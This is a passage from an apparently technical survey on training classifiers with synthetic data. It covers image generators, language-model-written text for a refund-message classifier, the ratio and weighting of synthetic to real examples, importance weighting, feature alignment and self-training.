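| Adamkiewicz and colleagues | None, with class names | Real images only | −28 to −63 points, replacing all real images |

The choice of baseline explains some of the disagreement. In the trauma tasks, classifiers trained on the real images without augmentation predicted the most common class every time, and several generators improved on that. If Zhang and colleagues had made only that comparison, their paper would have looked like another success. But weak baselines can't explain all of the disagreement, because Ktena and colleagues also compared their method with strong conventional augmentation on skin photographs, and generated images still did better in Australia.

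The amount of task data fits the pattern better. The clearest evidence comes from a comparison within one study. When Azizi and colleagues prompted Imagen with short class descriptions, the images made very poor training data, but after fine-tuning they came within four points of real ones. The group also lowered the guidance weight, so fine-tuning may not account for all of the improvement. The captions that Adamkiewicz and colleagues took from real photographs also support this explanation, because they gave the generator information about what real images contain. The results with skin photographs suggest that the task images need not all show the rare class. The generator had fewer than 50 labelled examples of melanoma, but it could learn how skin, lighting and cameras vary from many thousands of other skin photographs.

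Whether clear examples help also depends on why the classifier makes errors. If it misses melanoma because it has learned that the disease is rare, or because it has seen few cases in one sex, many clear examples split evenly between the sexes can correct it. Clear examples don't help a classifier that misses wounds because mud covers them. This difference would reconcile what Ktena and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues say about typical images, though no study has tested it by giving the same generated images to classifiers with each kind of error.

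The decline that Adamkiewicz and colleagues found with newer generators applies to generators prompted with class names and not fine-tuned, so the generator's age explains less than their results might suggest. None of these studies fine-tuned a generator from 2025 on a large set of task images, so newer generators may be as good a starting point as Imagen, or better.

For the bracket camera, prompting the latest generator with a class name is therefore the least promising option. The second factory can supply thousands of unlabelled pictures, and a generator adapted to these would at least learn how the lamps, stains and metal finish look there. Slightly altering pictures of real cracked brackets with Img2Img would take less work, provided an inspector checks that the cracks are still there. In either case, the developer should compare the result with AugMix alone on real brackets. The company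 may also have years of inspection pictures that nobody has checked for cracks, and searching those is the closest equivalent to what worked best for Geng and colleagues.

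## Producing text with language models

A language model can do much of the work of building a training set for a text classifier. Suppose a shop wants a small classifier that sorts customer messages into "refund request" and "other", but has only a few dozen labelled messages. The shop can have a language model label thousands of real messages from its archive, or have it write new messages for each label.

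Write *L*(*y*|*x*) for the labels that the model gives to real messages, and *G*(*x*|*y*) for the messages it writes when given a label. The two methods produce different training distributions:

$$\text{labelling: } Q(x)\,L(y\mid x)\qquad\qquad \text{writing: } P(y)\,G(x\mid y)$$

When a language model labels real messages, the inputs still come from the real distribution *Q*(*x*), so only the labels can be wrong. Systematic mistakes do the most damage, because the classifier learns them. For example, the model might label every complaint about a late repayment as "other". An employee can find such mistakes by reading a few hundred labelled messages. When the model writes the messages instead, the developer chooses the class frequencies *P*(*y*) and the labels are usually right, but the messages may differ from real ones in ways that checking the labels would not reveal.

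Labelling existing text is therefore safer if the shop has an archive. Generating new text is useful when the shop has no archive, when privacy rules prevent it from using the archive, or when the class is too rare to find, as in misuse detection, which a later section covers.

A generated refund request and a real one might look like this:

| Source | Message |
|---|---|
| Generated | "Hello, I recently ordered a pair of headphones from your store, but they stopped working after two days. I would like to request a full refund. Thank you for your help." |
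| Real | "sent the headfones back 3 wks ago and still no money?? also the app keeps logging me out" |

Both labels are correct. But if most of the generated messages resemble the first one, most will be polite, free of spelling mistakes and about the same length. Each will have a single topic and describe a typical case. They will also name their own class, because the prompt asked for a refund request and the model repeated the word "refund".

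A classifier trained on generated text can learn a shortcut even when every training label is correct. Suppose the word "refund" appears in 95% of generated refund requests and 2% of other generated messages, but in only 40% of real refund requests and 10% of other real messages. Some real customers write "I don't want a refund, just tell me where my parcel is". If the classes are equally common, a classifier that relies only on this word is right 96.5% of the time on generated messages and 65% of the time on real ones.

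### Subjective labels

The size of the loss depends on the task. In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5-Turbo write 3,000 texts per label for ten tasks. One version of the prompt described only the setting and the label, while the other also gave a few real examples and told the model to imitate them without simply rewriting them. They then fine-tuned BERT, a small pretrained language model, on either real texts or the same number of generated ones, and tested it on real texts. To rank the tasks by subjectivity, they asked 54 crowd workers which task in a pair depended less on personal interpretation.

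The macro-F1 scores for six of the tasks were:

| Task | Real texts | Generated without examples | Generated with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 95.3% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Spam text messages | 97.2% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| Emotion in Reddit comments | 93.7% | 72.7% | 81.9% |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 89.9% | 51.1% | 63.6% |
| Humour | 97.0% | 56.0% | 86.9% |

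Classifiers trained on texts generated without examples scored lower than those trained on real texts, by an average of 5.5 points on the four least subjective tasks and 27.4 points on the other six. Including real examples in the prompt reduced these gaps to about 4 and 11 points, but the examples came from a pool containing a tenth of the real training set, so labels were not really scarce.

Subjectivity may not fully explain the gap. When Li and colleagues had crowd workers label some of the texts, the workers agreed with each other on humour and sarcasm hardly more than chance would predict. Yet BERT trained on real texts scored 97.0% on humour and 89.9% on sarcasm, so the real texts must contain cues that the workers did not use, perhaps conventions of the websites the texts came from. A language model given only the label cannot reproduce such cues. Part of the gap may therefore be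 the loss of a shortcut that works on the benchmark's own test set.

### How much generated text is worth

Newer work suggests that generated texts can replace the first hundred or so real ones, but not the next few hundred. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3 70B to write texts in 11 languages, including Welsh, Telugu and English, for classifying sentiment, topic and intent (what a user wants a voice assistant to do), with ten real examples in each prompt. They fine-tuned a smaller multilingual model on 10 to 400 texts and repeated each run 20 times.

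Human and generated texts worked about equally well for training with up to about 100 texts. With 400, human texts were ahead by up to 5 points in English and German and up to 10 points in the other languages. Training on human texts also less often produced a classifier that did worse than guessing. The group attributes the stagnation with generated texts to their lack of variety, and had taken no steps to make them more varied.

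Small classifiers trained only on generated texts often classified the test texts better than Llama 3 70B itself did, by up to 40 points on intent in the less common languages. The large model would have labelled real texts poorly there, so using it to write training texts may have been better. On sentiment, the fine-tuned classifiers did not beat the large model, so using it to label real texts looks safer. The comparison also favours writing, because the large model was given ten real examples when it wrote texts and none when it classified them. Pecher and colleagues did not train a classifier on real texts labelled by the large model, which would have compared the two uses directly.

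Two studies from September 2026 seem to contradict each other about how much accuracy classifiers lose when they are trained on generated text instead of human text. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, trained classifiers to grade sentiment on a five-point scale. Training on human texts gave 58.1% accuracy, while training on the same number of texts from four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters gave 38.3% to 43.0%. On Yelp reviews, which none of the classifiers had trained on, accuracy was 57.1% with human training texts and 37.6% to 44.1% with generated ones.

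In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier trained on generated text performed almost as well as one trained on human text. They used 35 language models from nine providers to write comments on YouTube videos, then trained BERT to recognise seven emotion classes, including "neutral". Its macro-F1 was 0.64 when trained on about 38,000 human comments and 0.62 to 0.64 when trained on generated comments.

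The difference probably has much to do with where the labels came from. Tripto and colleagues used an existing emotion classifier to label everything, including the human test comments. BERT only had to learn to imitate that classifier, and comments from any source could help with this. The group also matched each human comment with a generated one about the same video, where applicable with the same emotion and a similar length. The class frequencies and lengths in the generated set were therefore based on thousands of real comments, which a developer with few examples would not have.

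In the sentiment task, by contrast, human annotators decided where "positive" ends and "very positive" begins, and a language model prompted for a "very positive" text may produce one that they would have called only "positive". This would be concept shift, like the mismatch between simulated and human labels for the jaw in rendered faces. A developer can check for it by having an employee label a sample of the generated messages under the shop's own rules, without seeing the prompts. If the employee often disagrees with the prompted label, the prompt needs a more exact definition of the class.

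Lago and colleagues also looked for differences in how easily a classifier learns the texts. If *p*ₜ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label after training step *t*, the confidence and variability of a text over *T* steps are

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-\gamma)^2}$$

A third measure, correctness, is the share of steps at which the classifier predicts the right label. By this measure, most of the generated sets for sentiment and emotion were easier than the human ones. Easy examples change a classifier little, as with generated images. But the sentiment texts from Llama 3.1 8B came close to the human ones on all three measures together, and the classifier trained on them still reached only 40.7%.

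None of these classification experiments tests the strongest current language models separately, so the losses could be smaller with those models. The results for image generators are a reason to test this rather than assume it.

### Making generated text more varied

Including real examples in the prompt is the best-supported remedy. In Li and colleagues' experiments, adding examples raised BERT's macro-F1 by 10.6 points on average and generally made the generated texts more varied. Lago and colleagues found that examples had no consistent effect on how easily classifiers learned the texts, but they used the same examples for every text in a dataset, whereas Li's group drew new ones each time. Rotating the examples is therefore sensible. Unlabelled real messages may also help, since they show the model how customers write. Test-set messages must stay out of the prompts because the model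 may copy them.

Another remedy is to vary the attributes that the prompt asks for, such as the product, the customer's mood or the length. Tripto and colleagues did this with "aspects" of a discussion, for example technical comparisons or short jokes. They measured variety by dispersion, the average dissimilarity of two comments:

$$D=\mathbb{E}\big[1-\max(0,\cos(\phi(c),\phi(c')))\big]$$

Here φ turns a comment into a list of features, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

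Using several language models also raises dispersion, provided that two comments from the same model are more alike than two from different models. If *K* models contribute equally, a random pair comes from the same model with probability 1/*K*, so

$$D_K=1-\frac{s_{\text{same}}}{K}-\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)s_{\text{different}}$$

where the two values of *s* are the average similarities. With similarities of 0.45 and 0.40, dispersion is 0.55 for one model, 0.575 for two and 0.59 for five, and it can never exceed 0.60. Tripto and colleagues likewise saw a steep rise with the first few models and little gain after that. Models from different providers differed more than models from the same one.

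On recent videos, for which a language model proposed the aspects without seeing any human comments, the dispersion by topic was:

| Comments | News | Pop culture | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models, no aspects | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| One model with aspects | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Several models with aspects | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Human | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Aspects raised dispersion more than extra models did. Changing only the sampling settings of a single model to make its word choices more random barely raised dispersion, from 0.56 to 0.57 in the main experiment.

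Greater variety barely improved the emotion classifiers. Their macro-F1 was 0.63 with one model, 0.62 with several, and 0.64 with aspects, whether one model or several were used. Matching to human comments may have removed some of the benefit, but the result is still a reason not to treat variety as a goal in itself.

In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated datasets at seven levels of diversity for two tasks, answering questions about long documents and completing short stories. They measured diversity as the number of different five-word sequences divided by the total number. They then fine-tuned language models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters and measured the loss on real data. More diversity generally lowered the loss, though not in every case. Models fine-tuned on real data always had a lower loss than those fine-tuned on generated data.

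At the highest levels, the generated stories were more diverse than the real ones, but their distribution was far from the real one and tended to move further away as diversity rose. When Zhu and colleagues added generated examples to about 2,000 real ones, the loss fell for question answering, where the two distributions were close, and rose for stories. They did not test classifiers, so the result applies to them only by analogy. For the shop, asking for refund requests in the style of a sea captain would raise the diversity score without representing any more real customers.

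Filtering can remove bad texts but cannot supply missing ones. Pecher and colleagues had the language model reject any of its texts that were, for example, in the wrong language, and checked some texts by hand. Lago and colleagues removed near-duplicates, using a threshold of 0.4 for approximate Jaccard similarity. Jaccard similarity is the number of elements two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. If the elements are words, two messages of ten different words each exceed the threshold when they share six, since 6/14 is about 0.43. Across their tasks, which also included grammatical analysis, Lago and colleagues often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many texts as they needed.

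In another experiment, classifiers were trained on a selected third of the generated texts. The third with the highest correctness tended to work best, particularly on data from other sources, while the hardest texts generally gave weaker results. A likely reason is that many of the hard texts had the wrong label.

### Telling generated messages from real ones

A developer can find many of the differences by training a second classifier to tell generated messages from real ones. This takes no labels beyond the origin of each message:

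1. Take equal numbers of real and generated messages, a thousand of each if possible, with roughly the same mix of classes.
2. Hold back a fifth for testing, keeping messages from the same customer or the same prompt on one side of the split.
3. Train a simple model, such as logistic regression on words, word pairs, punctuation and length, because its weights are easy to read.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-back messages, where guessing gives 50%.
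5. List the features with the largest weights, and read the real messages that the model most confidently calls real.

The last step is the most useful, because those messages show what the prompts have left out.

The accuracy is related to the total variation distance between the real distribution *Q* and the generated distribution *G*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of messages. The best possible accuracy is

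$$a^*=\frac{1+\text{TV}(Q,G)}{2}$$

An accuracy of 90% therefore means that the distance is at least 0.8, apart from sampling error. If the same labelling rule applies to both kinds of message, the refund classifier's error rates on real and generated messages can differ by at most this distance. High accuracy in telling the messages apart thus shows that they differ and that the refund classifier could do much worse on real ones, but not that it will. Odunlami and colleagues' network separated real from synthetic photographs almost perfectly, yet classifiers with lower error on the synthetic photographs still tended to have lower error on the real ones.

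What matters is how each feature relates to the class. For the shop, the frequencies might be:

| Feature | Generated, refund | Generated, other | Real, refund | Real, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sent from my phone" | 0% | 0% | 12% | 12% |
| Spelling mistake | 1% | 1% | 35% | 35% |
| The word "refund" | 95% | 2% | 40% | 10% |

The phone signature distinguishes real messages from generated ones but is unrelated to the class, so the developer can delete it and run the check again. Spelling mistakes are also unrelated to the class, but they can hide the words that the refund classifier relies on, so some generated messages should contain them. The word "refund" is the most serious problem, because it predicts the class much better in the generated messages than in real ones. The developer could forbid it in most of the prompts for refund requests and ask for it in some of the others. Filling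 in the two columns for real messages requires labels, but 40 labeled refund requests give a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, which is enough to tell 40% from 95%.

A score near 50% does not rule out important differences between the real and generated messages. The detector may be too simple to notice a difference in meaning, or may have too few messages to learn from. Even a perfect detector would score only 51% if the generated messages lacked a kind that makes up 2% of the real ones and the two sets were otherwise the same. The check also ignores the labels. If the generated messages were perfectly realistic but their two labels were swapped, the score would still be 50%, and the refund classifier would be wrong about nearly every customer. Repeating the check within each class would reveal the swap, as would testing the refund classifier on the labelled real messages that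 the shop has set aside.

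## Combining synthetic, real and unlabelled data

The developer of the bracket classifier may now have 60 real pictures of cracked brackets for training, thousands of simulated or generated ones, and an archive of unlabelled pictures from the second factory. The simplest way to use real and synthetic examples together is to minimise a weighted sum of their average losses:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(f(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j\big)$$

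Here *n* is the number of real examples, *m* the number of synthetic ones and λ the synthetic share of the loss. Pooling all the examples into one training set makes λ equal to *m*/(*n* + *m*), so with 60 real and 600 synthetic pictures, the real ones make up only 9% of the loss. But a developer can set λ separately from the number of pictures. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) describes object detectors trained with ten synthetic images per real one, where the program drew each training example from either pool with equal probability. Each real image therefore came up ten times as often as each synthetic one. However, a network that sees the same 60 real pictures so often may memorise them.

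### Synthetic first, real last

A developer can also pretrain the network on synthetic examples and then fine-tune it on real ones. *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data* (Wachter, Niehaus and Schöning, 2025) compared this with training on pooled data. The study used three kinds of synthetic image: CIFAR-10 classes drawn by Stable Diffusion, computer renderings of Lego bricks, and hand-drawn sketches in place of photographs. For each kind, the dataset size stayed constant while the synthetic share varied from 10% to 90%.

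Training on synthetic images first, then on real ones, gave higher accuracy than training on both together in 69 of 81 combinations of dataset, proportion of synthetic images and network type, with accuracy averaged over ten runs. The advantage was usually larger when more of the data were synthetic. For an image transformer on CIFAR-10 with 90% synthetic images, accuracy was about twice that of joint training. Under both procedures, the first 10% of real images brought the largest improvement.

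The order of training may not be the cause. When 90% of the data was synthetic, real images contributed only 10% of the joint networks' loss, while the other networks finished training on real images alone. The comparison did not include a joint run with λ = 0.5, which would separate the effect of order from that of weight. The networks were also deliberately basic, without pretrained weights or augmentation, and the convolutional one reached only 64% on CIFAR-10 even when trained entirely on real images. The older studies of object detectors that Wachter and colleagues cite disagree about which procedure is better.

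Joint training was consistently better for the convolutional network that learned from sketches. Wachter and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that black-and-white drawings turn its first layers into hard-edge detectors that later training on photographs can hardly change. As with other pretrained models, fine-tuning on the 60 real pictures will probably not remove a bias that those pictures don't contradict.

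### How much synthetic data to use

A simple calculation shows why there can be a best amount. Suppose the developer only wants to know the average length of a crack. Real cracks vary with standard deviation σ, the simulator's average is wrong by *b*, and simulated cracks are unlimited. Giving the simulator's average a weight of λ and the real average the rest leads to an expected squared error of

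$$(1-\lambda)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\lambda^2b^2,\qquad\text{lowest at}\qquad \lambda^*=\frac{\sigma^2/n}{\sigma^2/n+b^2}$$

The first term is chance variation in the real sample, and the second is the simulator's bias. If σ is 1 mm and *b* is 0.2 mm, the best weight for the synthetic data is 50% with 25 real cracks, 20% with 100 and 6% with 400.

The bias term has the same form in linear regression. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that if a fixed share *p* of the data is synthetic, the error generally stays above its minimum no matter how much data the developer adds. The remaining excess error is proportional to *p*² times the squared mismatch between the synthetic and real input-output relations, so reducing the share from 50% to 10% makes it 25 times smaller.

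Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, derived a best number of synthetic examples for kernel regression, a method that fits smooth curves to data:

$$M^*\;\propto\;\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{D}\Big)^{\frac{4r}{16r+1}}\,N^{\frac{12r+1}{16r+1}}$$

*N* is the number of real examples, σ² the noise in their labels, *D* the mismatch between the generator and the truth, and *r* a measure of smoothness. If *r* is 2, the exponent of *N* is about 0.76. With 16 times as many real examples, the best number of synthetic ones then rises only about eightfold, so the best ratio of synthetic to real examples halves. The formula comes from minimising an upper bound on the error, and it leaves out a constant factor.

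Shidani and colleagues tested the idea on a network that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. They trained it on 100 real scans, adding between 0.25 and 8 synthetic images per real one. The error fell until the ratio reached about two, then rose. Their formula predicted a best ratio of 1.958 from the original pixel values, but 0.12 when they rescaled the values to unit variance. They acknowledge this sensitivity, which makes the close match weak evidence for the formula. Their generator was also trained on the rest of a much larger set of scans from the same source, which a developer with only 100 scans would not have. They recommend one to two synthetic examples per real one, and more only if the generator is exceptionally accurate.

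Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data*, proved an error bound that contains no best ratio. One of its terms is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt m}$$

With 160 real and 5,000 synthetic images, the two parts are 0.079 and 0.014. Unlimited synthetic images would remove the 0.014 but leave the 0.079. Two other terms grow if the classifier gives different outputs for real and synthetic images in the same region of the input space, or if its outputs vary a lot within a region. The group added penalties based on these two terms to the training loss.

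They then fine-tuned CLIP on ten datasets, with 16 real images per class and 500 generated by a version of Stable Diffusion that they had adapted to those 16. Average accuracy rose from 84.2% with real images alone to 87.0%. More than half of this gain came from one dataset, aircraft models, where accuracy rose from 59.3% to 74.3%. On six of the other datasets, the gain was 0.4 to 0.6 points. The penalties contributed little, since accuracy on aircraft was already 72.5% without them.

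Nguyen and colleagues gave the real loss four times the weight of the synthetic loss on nine of the ten datasets, so λ was 0.2, below the 0.5 to 0.67 that corresponds to the advice from Shidani and colleagues. Yet Nguyen and colleagues used 31 synthetic images per real one, far more than Shidani and colleagues recommend. By the formula Nguyen and colleagues used, each real image counted 125 times as much as each synthetic one. A recommended ratio of synthetic to real examples is therefore of little use without the weight given to each kind.

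A generator adapted from Stable Diffusion also brings in knowledge from billions of outside images. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, excluded this by training four types of generator on nothing but the classifier's own training images. Their error bound includes a cost for the difference between real and generated images and a benefit for the larger training set. With α generated images per real one, these are

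$$\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,\text{TV}(P,G)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\alpha)\,n}}$$

where *P* is the real distribution here, *G* is the generated one and TV is the total variation distance. Take one generated image per real one and ignore constant factors and the other terms. With 100 real images, the bound improves only if the distance is below about 3%, and with 10,000 only if it is below 0.3%. Networks that separate real from generated images almost perfectly show that the distance is often close to 100%. Generated images sometimes help anyway, so the bound is too pessimistic to predict the result, and Kua and Song use it only to interpret trends.

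Kua and Song added between 0.2 and 8 generated images per real one. On CIFAR-100, images from the three better generators raised the accuracy of three networks but did little for the fourth, ResNet-18, which was already the most accurate. Because each network trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, adding images also meant training for more steps. When Kua and Song instead added the same number of ordinary altered copies of real images, they got most of the largest gains without a generator. A developer who omits this comparison may mistake the effect of longer training for the effect of synthetic data.

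They also ran a quick check on each generator, comparing a classifier's error on real test images with its error on newly generated ones. As with the generated messages, if the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error, the total variation distance is large. On five of the six datasets, generators with larger gaps tended to help less.

Experiments on other tasks found different best ratios of synthetic to real images. *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) tested thirty ratios, and *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) tested several mixtures based on 86 real photographs. Both added synthetic images to a fixed set of real ones. *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025), on a classifier that detects bubbles, and *SynGallery* (2026), on painting recognition, instead replaced real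 images with synthetic ones and kept the total constant.

| Task | Synthetic images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counting canola branches | Added | Error 1.069 with none, 0.988 with seven per real image, worse than with none beyond about 22 |
| Detecting waste | Added | Score 0.691 with none, 0.633 with 25% added, and no mixture better than none |
| Finding bubbles | Replaced real ones, 2,240 in total | Accuracy unchanged up to 25% synthetic, still at least 99.17% at 50–75%, clearly lower at 100% |
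| Recognising paintings | Replaced real ones, 12,403 in total | Score 67.2 with all real, 73.5 with all synthetic |

The paintings result is less surprising than it looks, because the synthetic images show real paintings rendered from several viewpoints, as if in a gallery, while the real images are studio photographs. The waste result is based on four training runs for the 25% mixture and one run for each of the others. On ImageNet, as described earlier, using one generated image per real image helped, but using nine did harm.

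The proportion of synthetic images and the value of λ have to be chosen by testing on real validation data. A coarse search is probably enough, since the canola error was nearly flat between 7 and 18 synthetic images per real one. The bracket developer could try 0, 1, 3 and 10 synthetic images per real one, with λ at 0.2 and 0.5, and use the same number of training steps each time.

### Importance weighting

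Weighting all examples in a pool equally assumes that they are equally relevant. Importance weighting instead gives more weight to the kinds of training examples that are more common in deployment than in training. Under covariate shift, the correct weight is the density ratio *w*(*x*) = *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*), where *P* is the training distribution and *Q* is the deployment distribution.

Suppose 80% of the training pictures show daytime scenes and 20% night scenes, while in use the proportions are reversed. The weights are

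$$w_{\text{day}}=\frac{0.2}{0.8}=0.25,\qquad w_{\text{night}}=\frac{0.8}{0.2}=4$$

If the classifier makes errors on 5% of day pictures and 20% of night pictures, its plain average error on the training mix is 8%. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.2 × 4 × 20% = 17%, which is the error rate in use. Training on the weighted loss makes errors on night pictures count for more.

The price is a less reliable average, because it depends mostly on a few examples. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

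$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{(80\times0.25+20\times4)^2}{80\times0.25^2+20\times4^2}=\frac{10{,}000}{325}\approx31$$

So 100 weighted examples carry about as much information as 31 drawn from the deployment distribution. Capping the weights at 2 would raise the equivalent number to 42, but night pictures would then make up 67% of the weighted total instead of 80%.

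For photographs, nobody knows *P*(*x*) or *Q*(*x*), so developers estimate the ratio with unlabelled pictures. They train a second classifier on equal numbers of training and deployment pictures to predict where each came from. If *c*(*x*) is the predicted probability that a picture came from deployment, then

$$w(x)=\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

In the example, 80 of every 100 night pictures come from deployment, so *c* is 0.8 and the weight is 4, which is the correct value.

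Weighting cannot make up for a training set with no night pictures. Every training picture then shows daytime and gets the same weight, 0.2, so the weights don't change the training. The average weight can still reveal the problem, because it should be close to 1. An average of 0.2 means that the training data represent only 20% of the pictures the classifier will be used on.

The same problem makes importance weighting unpromising for synthetic pictures. When a network can tell them from real ones almost perfectly, *c*(*x*) is close to 0 for nearly all of them, and the few that look most real get most of the weight. Weighting also has less effect on a large network that fits every training example, because a loss close to zero stays close to zero when multiplied by 4.

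### Learning which examples to keep

A program can learn the weights from a small set of labelled validation examples instead of estimating a density ratio. A selection network assigns each training example a weight. The program updates the classifier by one trial step using these weights, measures the classifier's loss on the validation examples and adjusts the selection network to reduce that loss.

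This often works worse than expected, and Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, explain why. Let *a*ᵢ measure how well the change that example *i* would make to the classifier agrees with the change that would reduce the validation loss. If each example has its own weight, the update is

$$w_i\;\leftarrow\;w_i+\frac{\eta}{S}\,\big(a_i-\bar a\big),\qquad \bar a=\frac{1}{S}\sum_k w_k a_k$$

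where *S* is the sum of the weights and η sets the step size. Suppose three examples have agreements of 3, 2 and 1. With equal weights the average is 2, so the first example gains weight, the third loses weight and the second keeps its own. Once the weights have moved to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the average is 2.33 and the second example starts to lose weight too. Du and colleagues prove that if the agreements stay constant, a single example ends up with all the weight.

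Real training is less extreme, because an example has less influence once the classifier fits it. Even so, a single example in a batch of 64 or 256 had between a twentieth and a quarter of the total weight. If one example has a quarter of the weight, the effective batch size is at most 16, and the direction of each update then depends heavily on which example has the most weight. In the experiments, the signal-to-noise ratio of these updates was about ten times lower for the selection network than for the classifier.

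To address this, the group used batches of 1,024 examples and gave the selection network more informative inputs, such as an example's distance from its nearest neighbours and from the centre of its class. They tested the method on four image benchmarks where the training images differed from the test images and about half the training data were synthetic.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
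| No selection | 68.3% |
| Keeping images whose CLIP features match the class | 68.3% |
| Importance weighting | 67.4% |
| An earlier selection network (MetaWeightNet) | 68.8% |
| Filtering with a classifier trained on the validation images | 70.9% |
| New selection network | 73.8% |
| The same, with batches of 64 | 71.0% |
| The same, with only the raw image as input | 68.2% |

Neither change is enough on its own, and selecting images by a plausible rule such as CLIP similarity gave no improvement on average. The two best methods learned from labelled images from the same distribution as the test images. On three of the benchmarks, the gain over no selection fell from 7.6 to 3.7 points with only five such images per class.

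None of the compared methods trained the final classifier directly on these validation images. A developer with a few labelled pictures from the second factory should try training on them first, since this is much simpler than learning a selection network, but will then need other labelled pictures for validation.

### Aligning features

Unlabelled pictures from the place of use can do more than set weights. The standard way to analyse their value is a bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), from *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier *h* with two classes,

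$$\text{err}_Q(h)\;\le\;\text{err}_P(h)+\tfrac12 d(P,Q)+J,\qquad J=\min_{h'}\big[\text{err}_P(h')+\text{err}_Q(h')\big]$$

A classifier's error in use is at most its error on the training distribution, plus a divergence term ½*d*, plus the lowest combined error that any single classifier of the chosen type achieves on both distributions. The term ½*d* is the largest difference between *P* and *Q* in how often two classifiers of that type disagree.

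The proof takes three steps. Let *h*\* be the best joint classifier.

1. In use, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree, so err_Q(*h*) is at most err_Q(*h*\*) plus their rate of disagreement under *Q*.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement under *P* plus ½*d*.
3. Under *P*, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most err_P(*h*) + err_P(*h*\*).

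The bound is the sum of these terms. A developer can measure the first with labelled training data and estimate the second with unlabelled pictures, but estimating *J* requires labels from the place where the classifier will be used.

Feature alignment tries to reduce the divergence. The developer splits the network into a body *g* and a head *h*, and adds a second head *c* that tries to tell from the features whether a picture came from training or from use. Training solves

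$$\min_{g,h}\;\max_{c}\;\big[\text{label loss}(h,g)-\mu\cdot\text{origin loss}(c,g)\big]$$

The head *c* learns to recognise an example's origin, while the body learns features that make the origin hard to recognise but still predict the label. If *c* does no better than chance, the two groups' features have similar distributions and the divergence between them is small.

Alignment can go wrong when class frequencies differ between simulated and real data. Suppose again that half the simulated brackets are cracked but only 10% of the real ones are. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both groups, the head labels the same share *r* of each group as cracked. Its error is at least |*r* − 0.5| on simulated brackets and at least |*r* − 0.1| on real ones, so the two errors sum to at least 0.4 for any *r*. A classifier that makes no errors in simulation is therefore wrong on at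 least 40% of real brackets. Alignment has removed the divergence but raised *J*, computed on the aligned features, to at least 0.4.

Zhao, des Combes and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this result in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*. They also gave an example in which the classes are equally common in both groups and the features align perfectly, but each class is matched with the opposite one. Low training error and well-aligned features are therefore not evidence of low error in use. If the developer knows how often cracks really occur, simulating them at that frequency removes the mismatch in class frequencies, but it doesn't prevent the classes from being matched wrongly.

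### Self-training and its errors

Self-training uses the classifier's own predictions as labels. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes it as alternating between labelling the unlabelled examples with the current classifier and training a new one on those labels. Many versions keep only predictions above a confidence threshold, such as 95%.

Self-training strengthens whichever label the first classifier gives to most of a group of similar pictures. Suppose the unlabelled archive contains 1,000 pictures of sound brackets with oil stains, and the network's features do not distinguish one stained bracket from another. If the first classifier wrongly labels 40% of them "cracked", the new one is trained on 600 labelled "sound" and 400 labelled "cracked". It makes the fewest errors on these labels by calling them all sound, so the mistakes disappear. If the first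 classifier wrongly labels 60% of them "cracked", the new one learns to label all 1,000 "cracked".

*SPA++* (2025) gives two conditions. The first predictions must be accurate, and the unlabelled data must follow the same distribution as the labelled data. A distribution shift violates the second condition and often the first. A confidence threshold does not help if the classifier confidently mistakes oil stains for cracks. An inspector should therefore check a random sample of 100 pictures that the classifier has labelled "cracked" before retraining.

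Unlabelled archives can also contain things that belong to none of the classes, such as empty trays. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) trained networks to recognise six kinds of animal in CIFAR-10 and varied how many of the unlabelled pictures came from other classes. When enough of them did, several methods did worse than training on the labelled pictures alone.

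Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) ran a broader test in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, adding unlabelled data to eight datasets with real distribution shifts, such as tissue slides from new hospitals and photographs from new wildlife cameras. Feature alignment, self-training and pretraining on the unlabelled data had limited success, and many methods did no better than training on the labelled data alone.

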